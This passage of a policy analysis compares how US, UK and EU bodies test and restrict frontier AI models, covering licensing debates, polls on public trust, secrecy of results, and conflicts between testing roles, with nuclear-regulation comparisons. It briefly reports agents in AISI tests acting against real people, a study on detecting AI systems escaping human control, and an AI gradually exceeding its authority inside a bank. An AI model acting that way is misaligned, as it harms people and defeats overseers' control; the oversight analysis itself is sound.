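OpenAI's delay was 13 days and Anthropic's withdrawal lasted 19. If a day of either does equal damage, a company benefits from cooperating when doing so reduces the chance of withdrawal by more than about 68 percentage points. The threshold falls to about 23 points if a day of withdrawal is three times as damaging because customers have already built the model into their work. The threefold difference is a guess, but the calculation shows how one intervention can change the behaviour of companies that the government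 never orders to do anything.

However, cooperating did not guarantee that a lab would be protected. Anthropic had been working with the administration for weeks before it received the letter. Labs have other reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts and an interest in finding flaws. A source told Axios that companies taking part want to be in the government's "good graces".

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. He argues that the president now decides what standards models must meet, who can use them early and when the public can have them. In his view, no single step created a licence, but together the steps have the same effect. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly described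 the order as creating an involuntary approval system in practice.

The administration can answer that no law requires developers to submit models, and that the order rules out using its provisions to create a licence. Just Security points out that a compulsory scheme would have needed authority from Congress, in an existing or new law. As things stand, a company willing to go to court could release a model without review and challenge any restriction, whereas releasing one without a licence required by statute would be illegal from the first day.

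Still, Conner's description fits the events of June and July better. Anthropic could not offer its models to foreigners without permission, and OpenAI gave up its planned launch at officials' request. Both cases happened before the framework was finished, so they are weaker evidence of how officials have behaved since August. If labs now submit models routinely and release them on schedule, the system may look much more voluntary than it did in June.

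A formal licence would treat developers better in some respects, because it would normally come with published criteria, an application process, written reasons and an appeal. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that nobody can check whether it was. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and a president with this much discretion could punish a critic or favour a company in which his family had invested. Conner raises these as possibilities and has no evidence that they explain the June letter. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

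Legislators of both parties raised similar doubts at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making policy through private letters to companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the multi-department review that ordinary export licence applications get.

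### The European AI Office

In Europe, the AI Office can demand a model for testing, a power that CAISI lacks. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

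Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The AI Office can ask for documents and access to the model. It can also commission an independent evaluation, which may include the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the Office finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, and the rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters.

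| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order for testing; export-control law for the June restrictions | The AI Act |
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Mainly those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Access for testers | By agreement with the developer | The AI Office can demand it |
| If a developer refuses | No penalty in the order, but officials point to export controls | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
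| Power over a release | A licence requirement for foreign users, which in June took the models away from everyone | Orders to reduce risks, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model |
| Published rules | The order, but not the framework or the benchmark | The act and a code of practice |

The AI Office has mostly used persuasion. Before August it collected information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss with a company how it assesses and reduces risks. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these talks the "first tool of choice" and promises to continue them, perhaps more intensively. It reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The document does not mention any compulsory evaluation, or any release that changed because of the talks.

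Under the European system, a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before launching a model, so the system is not strictly a release gate. It resembles the supervision of ordinary products, in which the manufacturer must meet the rules and the authority can step in if the manufacturer does not.

If Amazon had taken its discovery about Fable 5 to Brussels in August, the AI Office would probably have begun by asking Anthropic for an explanation. It could then have demanded access to test the bypass and, if the test confirmed a serious risk, ordered better safeguards or a withdrawal. Anthropic would have known in advance which powers the office had and what penalties it might face for refusing, and could have challenged a formal decision in the EU's courts. The same law would have applied to competitors with a similar flaw.

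All this would probably have taken longer than the three days between the release of Fable 5 and Lutnick's letter. If the bypass had been as dangerous as the administration believed, speed would have mattered a great deal. Discretion also lets officials respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee. But a statute can provide for emergencies too, for example by allowing a short suspension that lapses unless the authority publishes its reasons. Conner wants something close to this from Congress.

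A published duty also achieves little if nobody enforces it. The American government has shown that it will take a leading model off the market, while the AI Office has so far relied on developers wanting to avoid a dispute. That may be enough, because most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice, and a company is more likely to answer questions in a dialogue if it knows that the next request could be compulsory. Washington also depends on this kind of pressure, but the EU's rules are published, so developers can read them.

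California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's requirements to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

The American and European systems could conflict. Conner's list of open questions includes whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Office could demand access to a model that an American lab wants to sell in Europe, while the US government forbids the lab to provide it.

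## Public trust: surveys and the publication of results

The American testing framework is secret, and the EU's AI Office settles most matters in talks with developers, so the public in both places learns little about how officials check the models it uses. Polls show clear support for having someone check them, but views on who should do it are much less clear.

### Support for testing

Most organisations that have polled people about testing have an interest in AI policy. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry between states, on the 2025 survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group. The Institute for Family Studies, which published *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*,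 opposes White House efforts to stop states regulating AI. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* summarises polling published in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Verasight, a polling company, paid for the survey in its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) itself.

| Poll | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Who should run safety tests before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
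| Ada Lovelace Institute, December 2025 | UK public | Compulsory safety testing | 82% support |
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | The White House's proposal to vet AI systems | 82% support, 4% oppose |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Government safety testing of AI models | 59% support, 23% oppose |
| AIPI, same poll | The same voters | Required or voluntary review before release | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
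| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Compulsory review by independent evaluators before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |

The size of the majorities supporting testing depends heavily on the question. AIPI's poll, which found 59% support, first told people that critics thought testing could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI development. That probably explains part of the gap with the Institute for Family Studies' poll a month earlier, which found 82% support. The earlier poll presented testing as a White House proposal, and 90% of Trump voters supported it, compared with 79% of Kamala Harris voters.

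Verasight's 89% has a different explanation. People with no opinion seem to have had to pick a side, since supporters and opponents add up to 100%. The poll took place a week after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% chose the option that they didn't know enough about the situation, and very few of them can have known what CAISI is.

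The alternatives offered matter even more. When AIPI asked people to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban. When the choice was between a ban and compulsory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% preferred the safety measures. Campaigners for a halt and AI developers could therefore each quote an AIPI result that supports their position. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. AIPI's results suggest that many of those people might accept compulsory safety measures instead.

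The polls provide little evidence of what people would give up for AI safety. In Gallup's survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, but 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup did not ask which rules they meant. A minister also cannot tell from a general preference for testing whether people would accept a three-month delay to a useful medical model.

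### Trust in the tester

When people can choose only between the government and the companies, more choose the government. In AIPI's poll, 62% wanted the government to set safety standards for the most advanced models and evaluate whether companies met them, while 24% preferred to leave both tasks to the companies. Verasight found that 49% would generally give the final say in a dispute over safety to the government and 16% to the company.

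People can want the government to do a job without being confident that it will do it well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

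Much of this distrust depends on which party holds the presidency. The Pew Research Center found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. By 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacked confidence. A testing institute that looks like part of the president's team may therefore gain trust among one party's supporters and lose it among the other's whenever the presidency changes parties.

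In Gallup's survey, 72% chose independent experts as testers, more than chose either alternative. The answers add up to 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one. Those who chose independent experts do not necessarily support AISI or CAISI, which employ experts but are government bodies. Some may have been thinking of universities or private evaluators.

In a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at six or more out of ten (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose someone, more than half picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business.

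Sargent and colleagues also tested how the two answers were related. Other things being equal, people who rated monitoring at ten instead of six had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". The figure was about 1.6 for the US government and about 0.7 for private firms. The people who care most about oversight therefore lean towards international bodies, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants testers to verify a treaty. However, respondents might trust different organisations to operate an AI system and to test it.

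British surveys also find more support for outside control than for self-regulation. In November 2024 NatCen, a social research organisation, surveyed 3,513 UK residents for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. Over 75% said government or independent regulators, not companies alone, should oversee AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. That figure combines government with independent regulators, so it can't show whether people would trust a body that answers to a minister.

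### Why people might need someone to check for them

Someone could use a chatbot for a year without learning whether it could help a stranger attack a hospital. The developer may know, but it has a product to sell. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were meant mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. People who want a justified opinion therefore have to rely on someone who has access to the model, knows how to test it, and has no stake in the result.

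Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a simple version of this argument in 2025, when he said he wanted there to be a place that checks models. In Britain, the argument often has an economic purpose. The Oxford Internet Institute said in a statement about a 2025 study of British attitudes that governments have a legitimate role in making AI safe and in building healthy public attitudes to its risks and benefits. It expects the resulting trust to help the government's growth agenda. This purpose is reasonable as long as testing takes priority, because a government that mainly wants people to adopt AI has a reason to play down a bad result.

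Neither institute fully meets the three conditions. Developers can refuse to give AISI access, and both institutes belong to governments that want their AI industries to grow. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes informal reporting to the White House that puts CAISI's independence in further doubt. Even without proof of its independence, an institute can publish enough for outsiders to check its conclusions.

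### What the two institutes publish

AISI publishes detailed results about named American models. In 2026 it released figures on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest systems, disclosed the router error that made its hardest network easier, and reported that agents in its own tests had acted against real people. The last two disclosures suggest that AISI is not concerned only with its reputation.

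AISI's publication record has gaps, though. It published its GPT-6.2 Astra results more than two weeks after the tests ended, when the model was already on sale. The public learned from a newspaper that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

CAISI publishes a much smaller share of its work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but its best-known reports are the handful about Chinese models. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the president's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to continue testing and sharing results within the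 government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This concern is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weak reason to withhold the list of models tested or the general conclusions.

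On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reported pause. He asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that the research helps American companies that develop models and benchmarks (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

The pause did not last long for Chinese models. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), 38 days after the Journal's story. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI appeared the same month. Neither release was a public announcement that the pause was over, and CAISI is not known to have published a report devoted to an American model since June.

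The Commerce Department also took its announcement of the May testing agreements off its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The June instruction can't fully explain this, because CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had already left these findings out.

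The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That was too sweeping, since the center published draft guidance on uplift later that month. The center seems freer to publish methods than results, and freer to publish results about Chinese companies than about American ones.

Selective publication can mislead people even if every report is accurate. Suppose an institute runs 40 evaluations, 30 with reassuring results and ten with worrying ones. If it publishes 27 of the reassuring results and three of the worrying ones, readers will think that one evaluation in ten found cause for concern, when the true figure is one in four. Medical researchers reduce a similar problem by registering trials before they start. A testing institute could publish a list of the models it has tested, what it tested them for and when, and still keep the dangerous findings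 secret.

### The hidden framework

The administration has been even more secretive about the rules for testing. It decided to show its voluntary framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

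The framework is not classified, so secrecy law does not require officials to keep it from the public. An official quoted by The Next Web said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials also told companies they planned a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

The criticism has come from across the political spectrum. *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that voluntary testing under unpublished rules will not reassure anyone. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication, Stan reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in early November the administration declined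 to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The framework might still improve security, because a company can fix a flaw without the public hearing of it. It is much less useful for reassuring the public, because a citizen who hears that a model has been through the process doesn't know what the testers looked for or what would have counted as a failure.

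### Can approval make people too confident?

A government's approval could make people less careful with a model that is still dangerous. Suppose testing leads developers to remove a share *s* of the harmful failures in each hour of use, and approval leads people to use the model without supervision for a share *g* more hours. Total harm changes by a factor of

(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*)

and rises when *g* is greater than *s* / (1 − *s*). If testing removes 30% of the failures, harm rises once unsupervised use grows by more than about 43%. People would also get more benefit from the extra use, but they would be taking more risk than they realised.

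People can also take approval to cover things nobody tested. The American order's benchmark covers only hacking, while 87% of voters in the Institute for Family Studies' poll wanted tests of how AI affects children and families. A parent who hears that the government has reviewed a chatbot could easily assume someone has checked whether it is suitable for a child.

The usual remedy is to publish the limits along with the result. A useful report would give the version tested, the methods, the failures, and the risks the testers did not examine or could not resolve. NIST did part of this when it warned about scores in its AI Technology Evaluation, as did AISI when it listed the ways Zero Energy differed from a real network.

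Most people will read only the headline, so they depend on journalists and other scientists to check the details. Journalists and scientists could compare Lutnick's warning about foreign AI with CAISI's report on DeepSeek. When he said that officials had approved Fable 5, they had no CAISI report on it to check his statement against.

An institute would not solve the problem by refusing to publish any judgement, because companies would still make favourable claims about their own models. But it should avoid a simple pass mark, which is easy to put in an advertisement and leaves out everything the testers were unsure about.

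### Have published tests changed trust or behaviour?

There is little evidence so far that published test results have changed public trust. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,152 American adults in June, found that trust in AI was low and had hardly changed in a year. The share who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI had risen from 60% to 68%. AISI and CAISI published several prominent results during that year, but most people probably never heard of those results, so the survey can't show how people react when they do.

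The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Respondents were predicting their own reaction to laws, which AISI cannot make.

There are more signs of an effect on organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acted on AISI's GPT-6.2 Astra results the same day, though it is too early to know how many companies followed its advice. After CAISI's mixed findings on GLM-5.2, Z.ai published hacking scores for the next version, GLM-5.3, including one on a benchmark that CAISI uses. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. CAISI's report may have influenced that decision, but people were already arguing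 about whether open models with strong hacking skills were too dangerous to release.

A fairly cheap experiment could measure the effect on trust. Researchers would show one group of people a real report from AISI or CAISI and another group only the developer's announcement, then ask both how much they would trust the model. With about 1,400 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share who trust it. They should test unfavourable reports as well as favourable ones, because raising trust in a dangerous model would be harmful.

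## Where the four jobs conflict inside one institute

An honest report about a dangerous model can inform the public, but it can also help attackers, stop the developer's launch or give a rival state an advantage. An institute with all four jobs would have to decide whom its report was for each time it made a serious finding, while an institute with only one job could decide that in advance.

### One finding in March

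Suppose an American company gives CAISI a new model on 1 March and plans to release it on 31 March. On 5 March the testers find that it can break into a hardened company network in nine out of ten runs. It usually gets in through a previously unknown flaw in remote-login software that thousands of real companies use. The software's maker expects to need until 20 April to write a fix and get most customers to install it. Suppose also that the United States and China have signed a treaty limiting AI.

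| Job | Who has to know | How soon | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Security agencies, the software's maker, then the companies that use it | The same day for the agencies and the maker | The full route for the maker; protective steps for everyone else |
| Release gating | The authority that decides, and the developer | In time to act before 31 March | Success rate, methods, strength of the safeguards, and reasons a court could review |
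| Treaty verification | The other parties, including China | By the treaty's deadline, probably within weeks | Enough for their experts to repeat the test |
| Public reassurance | Anyone deciding whether to use the model or what laws to ask for | Before 31 March | The conclusion, the version tested, and what the testers did not examine |

If CAISI publishes the finding on 30 March, attackers will learn that such a route exists three weeks before most companies have closed it. If it waits until 20 April, customers will have used the model for almost three weeks without knowing what it can do. CAISI could publish the success rate and leave out the route, much as AISI did with its Zero Energy results. That would satisfy most citizens, but not Chinese officials, who could not repeat the test without learning about the flaw.

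The jobs also end at different times. A release authority might reasonably approve the model on 31 March if the developer adds safeguards that stop customers from using it for break-ins. The people assessing threats would have to keep working, because a thief who stole the model could try to remove the safeguards.

### What to keep secret, and for how long

An intelligence agency may itself want to keep the flaw secret, so that it can use it to spy on foreign networks before it is repaired. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly exploited for years before hackers stole and published its tool. If CAISI told only the NSA about the flaw on 5 March, CAISI could not be sure that the software's maker would hear about it promptly. Requiring CAISI to tell the maker directly would help, but it might make the NSA less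 willing to share its own secrets with CAISI.

Some secrecy is compatible with public rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export rules for encryption have long made public which key lengths they cover, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants the same for AI reviews. The government would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, along with yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also give prompt public notice whenever a review led to a restriction. Only the specific technical findings would stay secret.

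Under these rules, the public would learn that officials had reviewed the March model and whether they had restricted it. That is less than AISI publishes, because it leaves out the success rate, but it would not help anyone find the flaw in the login software.

Two bodies could also divide the work. In the June letter released by his office, Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise in protecting critical systems and CAISI's open research, which helps private testers improve their methods and warns businesses about insecure Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the two work together. They do so on general advice. In October, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center joined CAISI and other agencies in issuing guidance on AI incidents (NSA, 2026). Agreeing on when to publish a finding about a particular company's model is much harder.

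### Keeping the developer's goodwill

CAISI learned so much about the March model because the developer supplied a version without safeguards. If the finding prevents the launch, the developer may send only the finished product next time, or send it later. Testers who expect this have a reason to soften their conclusions.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect AI systems escaping human control, describes the same problem in Britain. It says AISI has better access to unreleased models than any other independent body, but cites earlier research finding that such close cooperation with companies reduces willingness to pursue tougher enforcement. Anthropic's refusal to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release shows how quickly access can end.

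One remedy is for the institute to test models and a separate authority to decide whether to release them. The testers would then not have to weigh a model's commercial value, but the developer would still know that their report was going to that authority. American aviation separates the two roles more completely. Pilots report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally does not use these reports to punish them. NASA can remove the names because the regulator wants to learn about hazards, not particular pilots. An authority deciding whether to release a model could not use anonymous reports in this way, because it has to know which model each report is about.

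A law requiring companies to give testers access would therefore protect the testers more than a separate decision-maker would, because they would no longer have to please a company to see its next model.

### Sharing with allies and with China

Goodwill also limits what an institute can tell other governments. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should give to the international network of testing institutes. Under its provisional method, the institutes should withhold information for now if it contains a company's secrets, or if a leak could help someone build a stronger model or misuse one. If neither is true, they should share it, and if there is doubt, they should decide case by case.

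| Default | Kinds of information | The March finding |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Testing standards and software, definitions of an incident, lessons about running an institute | How CAISI scores an attack on a test network |
| Decide each time | Results once a model is on the market, detailed methods, early research, forecasts | The success rate after 31 March; the tools CAISI gave the model |
| Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of security incidents at labs | Everything CAISI learned on 5 March |

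Thurnherr worries that companies would withhold information from an institute that shared too much of it, and that leaked results could point rivals towards research they had not thought worth trying. She expects withholding to become less of a concern if institutes gain the power to demand information.

Her defaults are for a network in which China was not a founding member, and even there, most of the network would not learn of the March finding until after release. Treaty verification would need nearly the opposite. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would give the American and Chinese governments everything its technical body received or produced. If CAISI had both jobs, its staff would have to help companies defend against Chinese hackers while giving Chinese inspectors a detailed account of an attack that still worked.

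The United States and the Soviet Union faced a milder version of this conflict over missiles. A missile on a test flight radios back measurements of its performance, called telemetry, and each country's intelligence services tried to intercept the other's. START I, the arms-reduction treaty they signed in 1991, required both countries to broadcast telemetry without encryption, with limited exceptions, and to exchange recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Each could then check whether the other's missiles stayed within the treaty's limits.

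Both countries continued to spy on each other. The arrangement worked because the treaty specified which facts each country had to hand over about its own missiles, and neither had to reveal what it had learned by spying or how it planned to defeat the other's missiles. An AI treaty could similarly require governments to exchange scores on agreed tests but let them keep the details of working attacks secret.

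AI models are harder to check than missiles in several ways. Radars and satellites can detect a missile launch, but a company can test a model unnoticed inside a building. Physics links a missile's acceleration to the weight it carries, whereas a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers tried. A recording of a missile's flight does not give the other country a missile, but anyone who reads a full record of a successful break-in can learn how to repeat the attack.

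### Promoting an industry while judging it

CAISI's mandate includes defending American technology against burdensome foreign rules. If the Commerce Department were trying to sell American AI to a foreign government in March, a public warning about the new model could spoil the sale. Even without an order to hide the finding, a manager could decide that it needed further study until the buyer had signed.

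The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was in a similar position from 1954, when Congress told it to encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. It also continued to make weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that these duties were incompatible in one agency, and that the AEC gradually lost credibility on safety because it put its military and promotional work first.

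*U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes an early example. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an experimental reactor in Michigan, later called Fermi 1. Expert advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reported that they lacked the information to be confident that it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld their report from the state's governor and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Its chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the AEC granted a conditional construction permit.

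Congressional staff then suggested public hearings, publication of safety reports, and separate agencies for promotion and regulation. Congress adopted the first two ideas in 1957, but the staff thought the industry was too young for separate agencies, and the AEC agreed in a 1961 study. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the duties separated, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that abolished the AEC, and its two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of commercial reactors, and the other successor took over research and development.

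The AEC's publication rules took effect in 1957, 17 years before its functions were separated, so an AI institute could adopt similar rules without waiting for a reorganisation. But the AEC kept losing credibility after 1957, which suggests that such rules may not be enough.

The separation was also incomplete. The Energy Department, which now does the AEC's former development work, still approves its own research reactors. A 2025 executive order directed the NRC to speed up its review of designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, and to examine only the risks those departments had not addressed. An AI release authority could lose much of its independence in the same way if it had to accept the results of another agency's secret test.

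The AEC is an imperfect model for CAISI, which cannot license anything. The AEC also had to coax cautious electricity companies into building reactors, while AI companies hardly need encouragement. Separation is therefore easier to justify for AI, because another office could take over CAISI's promotional work with little harm to the industry. But the government had most of the early nuclear expertise, whereas AI companies now employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so dividing a small government staff would be more harmful.

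Since 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had the jobs of spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checking that countries do not divert its help to weapons. The combination has lasted partly because the promise of technical help gives countries a reason to accept inspectors. National regulators license the reactors, so the IAEA does not have to decide whether to forbid a product it promotes. Ponangi and Lutz note that the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted under the IAEA's auspices, requires countries that join it to keep their regulators effectively separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy.

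The IAEA is therefore a reasonable precedent for combining promotion with treaty verification, but not for combining it with release gating. An international AI agency could offer computing power or useful models to countries that accepted inspections. Its inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can weigh and seal uranium, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites without discovering the country's secret weapons programme, and an undeclared model would probably be easier to hide than a uranium plant.

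### Who checks the NSA's standard?

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, criticised the NSA's role in the American review. She argued that the agency's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

The White House order makes this slightly less clear-cut. Other agencies help develop the secret benchmark, and the NSA's director must consult CISA and two White House officials before deciding. Those officials could spot a mistake, but they all work for the same administration, and none can overrule the director. If the threshold were too high, the March model might escape review, and nobody outside the government would know why.

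Liu's remedy is to have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. Universities or nonprofits run these centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings and cybersecurity staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early. In August, De Mooy put the number of partners at roughly 100 and said no criteria had been published.

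The assessors would be independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and the NSA sponsors one of the centers Liu suggests, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such a center might catch technical mistakes, but it would be badly placed to tell Congress that its own sponsor had set the wrong threshold. Letting it report to Congress or to an inspector general would strengthen the proposal.

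### Why not just split the jobs?

Governments have few people who can do this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs joining AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most federal employees, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the limit. Four competing government bodies would have to recruit from the same small group.

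Four separate institutes would also repeat much of the same work. Let *c* be the time needed to get access to a model, connect it to tools and bring out its full ability, and let *s* be the extra time needed to write up the results for each job. One institute doing all four jobs needs *c* + 4*s*, while four separate ones need 4(*c* + *s*). If *c* is 20 person-weeks and *s* is five, one institute needs 40 person-weeks for each model and four need 100. The developer would have to support four sets of testers, and a leak could come from any of them.

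Some repetition is useful, since one team may miss an ability that another finds. Thurnherr warns of a "monoculture" if institutes avoid all duplicate work. Two laboratories that shared their results with all four authorities would provide a second opinion and need 2*c* + 4*s*, or 60 person-weeks, which is much less work than four complete institutes would need.

The small number of frontier developers is also a reason to favour public testing. In its critique of OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

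A combined body may neglect some of its jobs. Bollinger and colleagues want a new international body to watch for AI systems escaping control, separate from national-security work and emergency response. They think a body that handled both monitoring and emergency response might do neither well. A monitor focused on national security might watch foreign adversaries closely but overlook an AI system gradually exceeding its authority inside a bank at home.

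### Designs that separate the decisions

Combining the jobs is useful mainly because they can share testing, but they conflict mainly over what to do with the results. One laboratory could therefore test for several authorities.

The Federation's proposed National AI Laboratory is a partial version of this. It would be a federally funded center under the Commerce Department, exempt from some of the hiring rules that constrain CAISI. A pilot with a few dozen staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full version, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and costs about $130 million a year. Such centers have recently taken about 18 months to set up.

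The proposed laboratory would test for security risks, support export promotion and advise on export controls, all for one department. In the March case, its staff might advise the same officials on whether the model was dangerous, whether to restrict it and how to sell it abroad. The design would solve the staffing problem but recreate the AEC's conflict of interest. A laboratory that reported separately to a release authority, the security agencies and Congress would be safer if none of them could stop it from reporting to the others.

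Statutory independence would protect an institute from the government of the day. The law that created the NRC barred any other official or agency from supervising or directing it. The American regulator that ControlAI proposes would also be independent, and would sit outside the department that now houses CAISI. This would remove the pressure to promote exports, but the agency would both test models and rule on them, so developers would have even more reason to be guarded with its testers.

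Critics also fear that a new agency would serve the industry or whoever holds power. An article in War on the Rocks replies that the present system is more vulnerable to capture, because without a proper institution, what the public gets can depend on companies' unchecked claims. This is a good argument for an independent body, but legal independence does not guarantee an adequate budget, and the 2025 order to the NRC shows that a president can still pressure such a body.

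A more industry-led design is also under discussion. According to Lawfare, the White House is reportedly considering a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. A body like FINRA could pay higher salaries than the government, but it would bring the testers nearer to the companies they judge unless a public authority supervised it closely. The Federation of American Scientists proposes almost the opposite, a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund outside evaluators to make them less dependent on developers.

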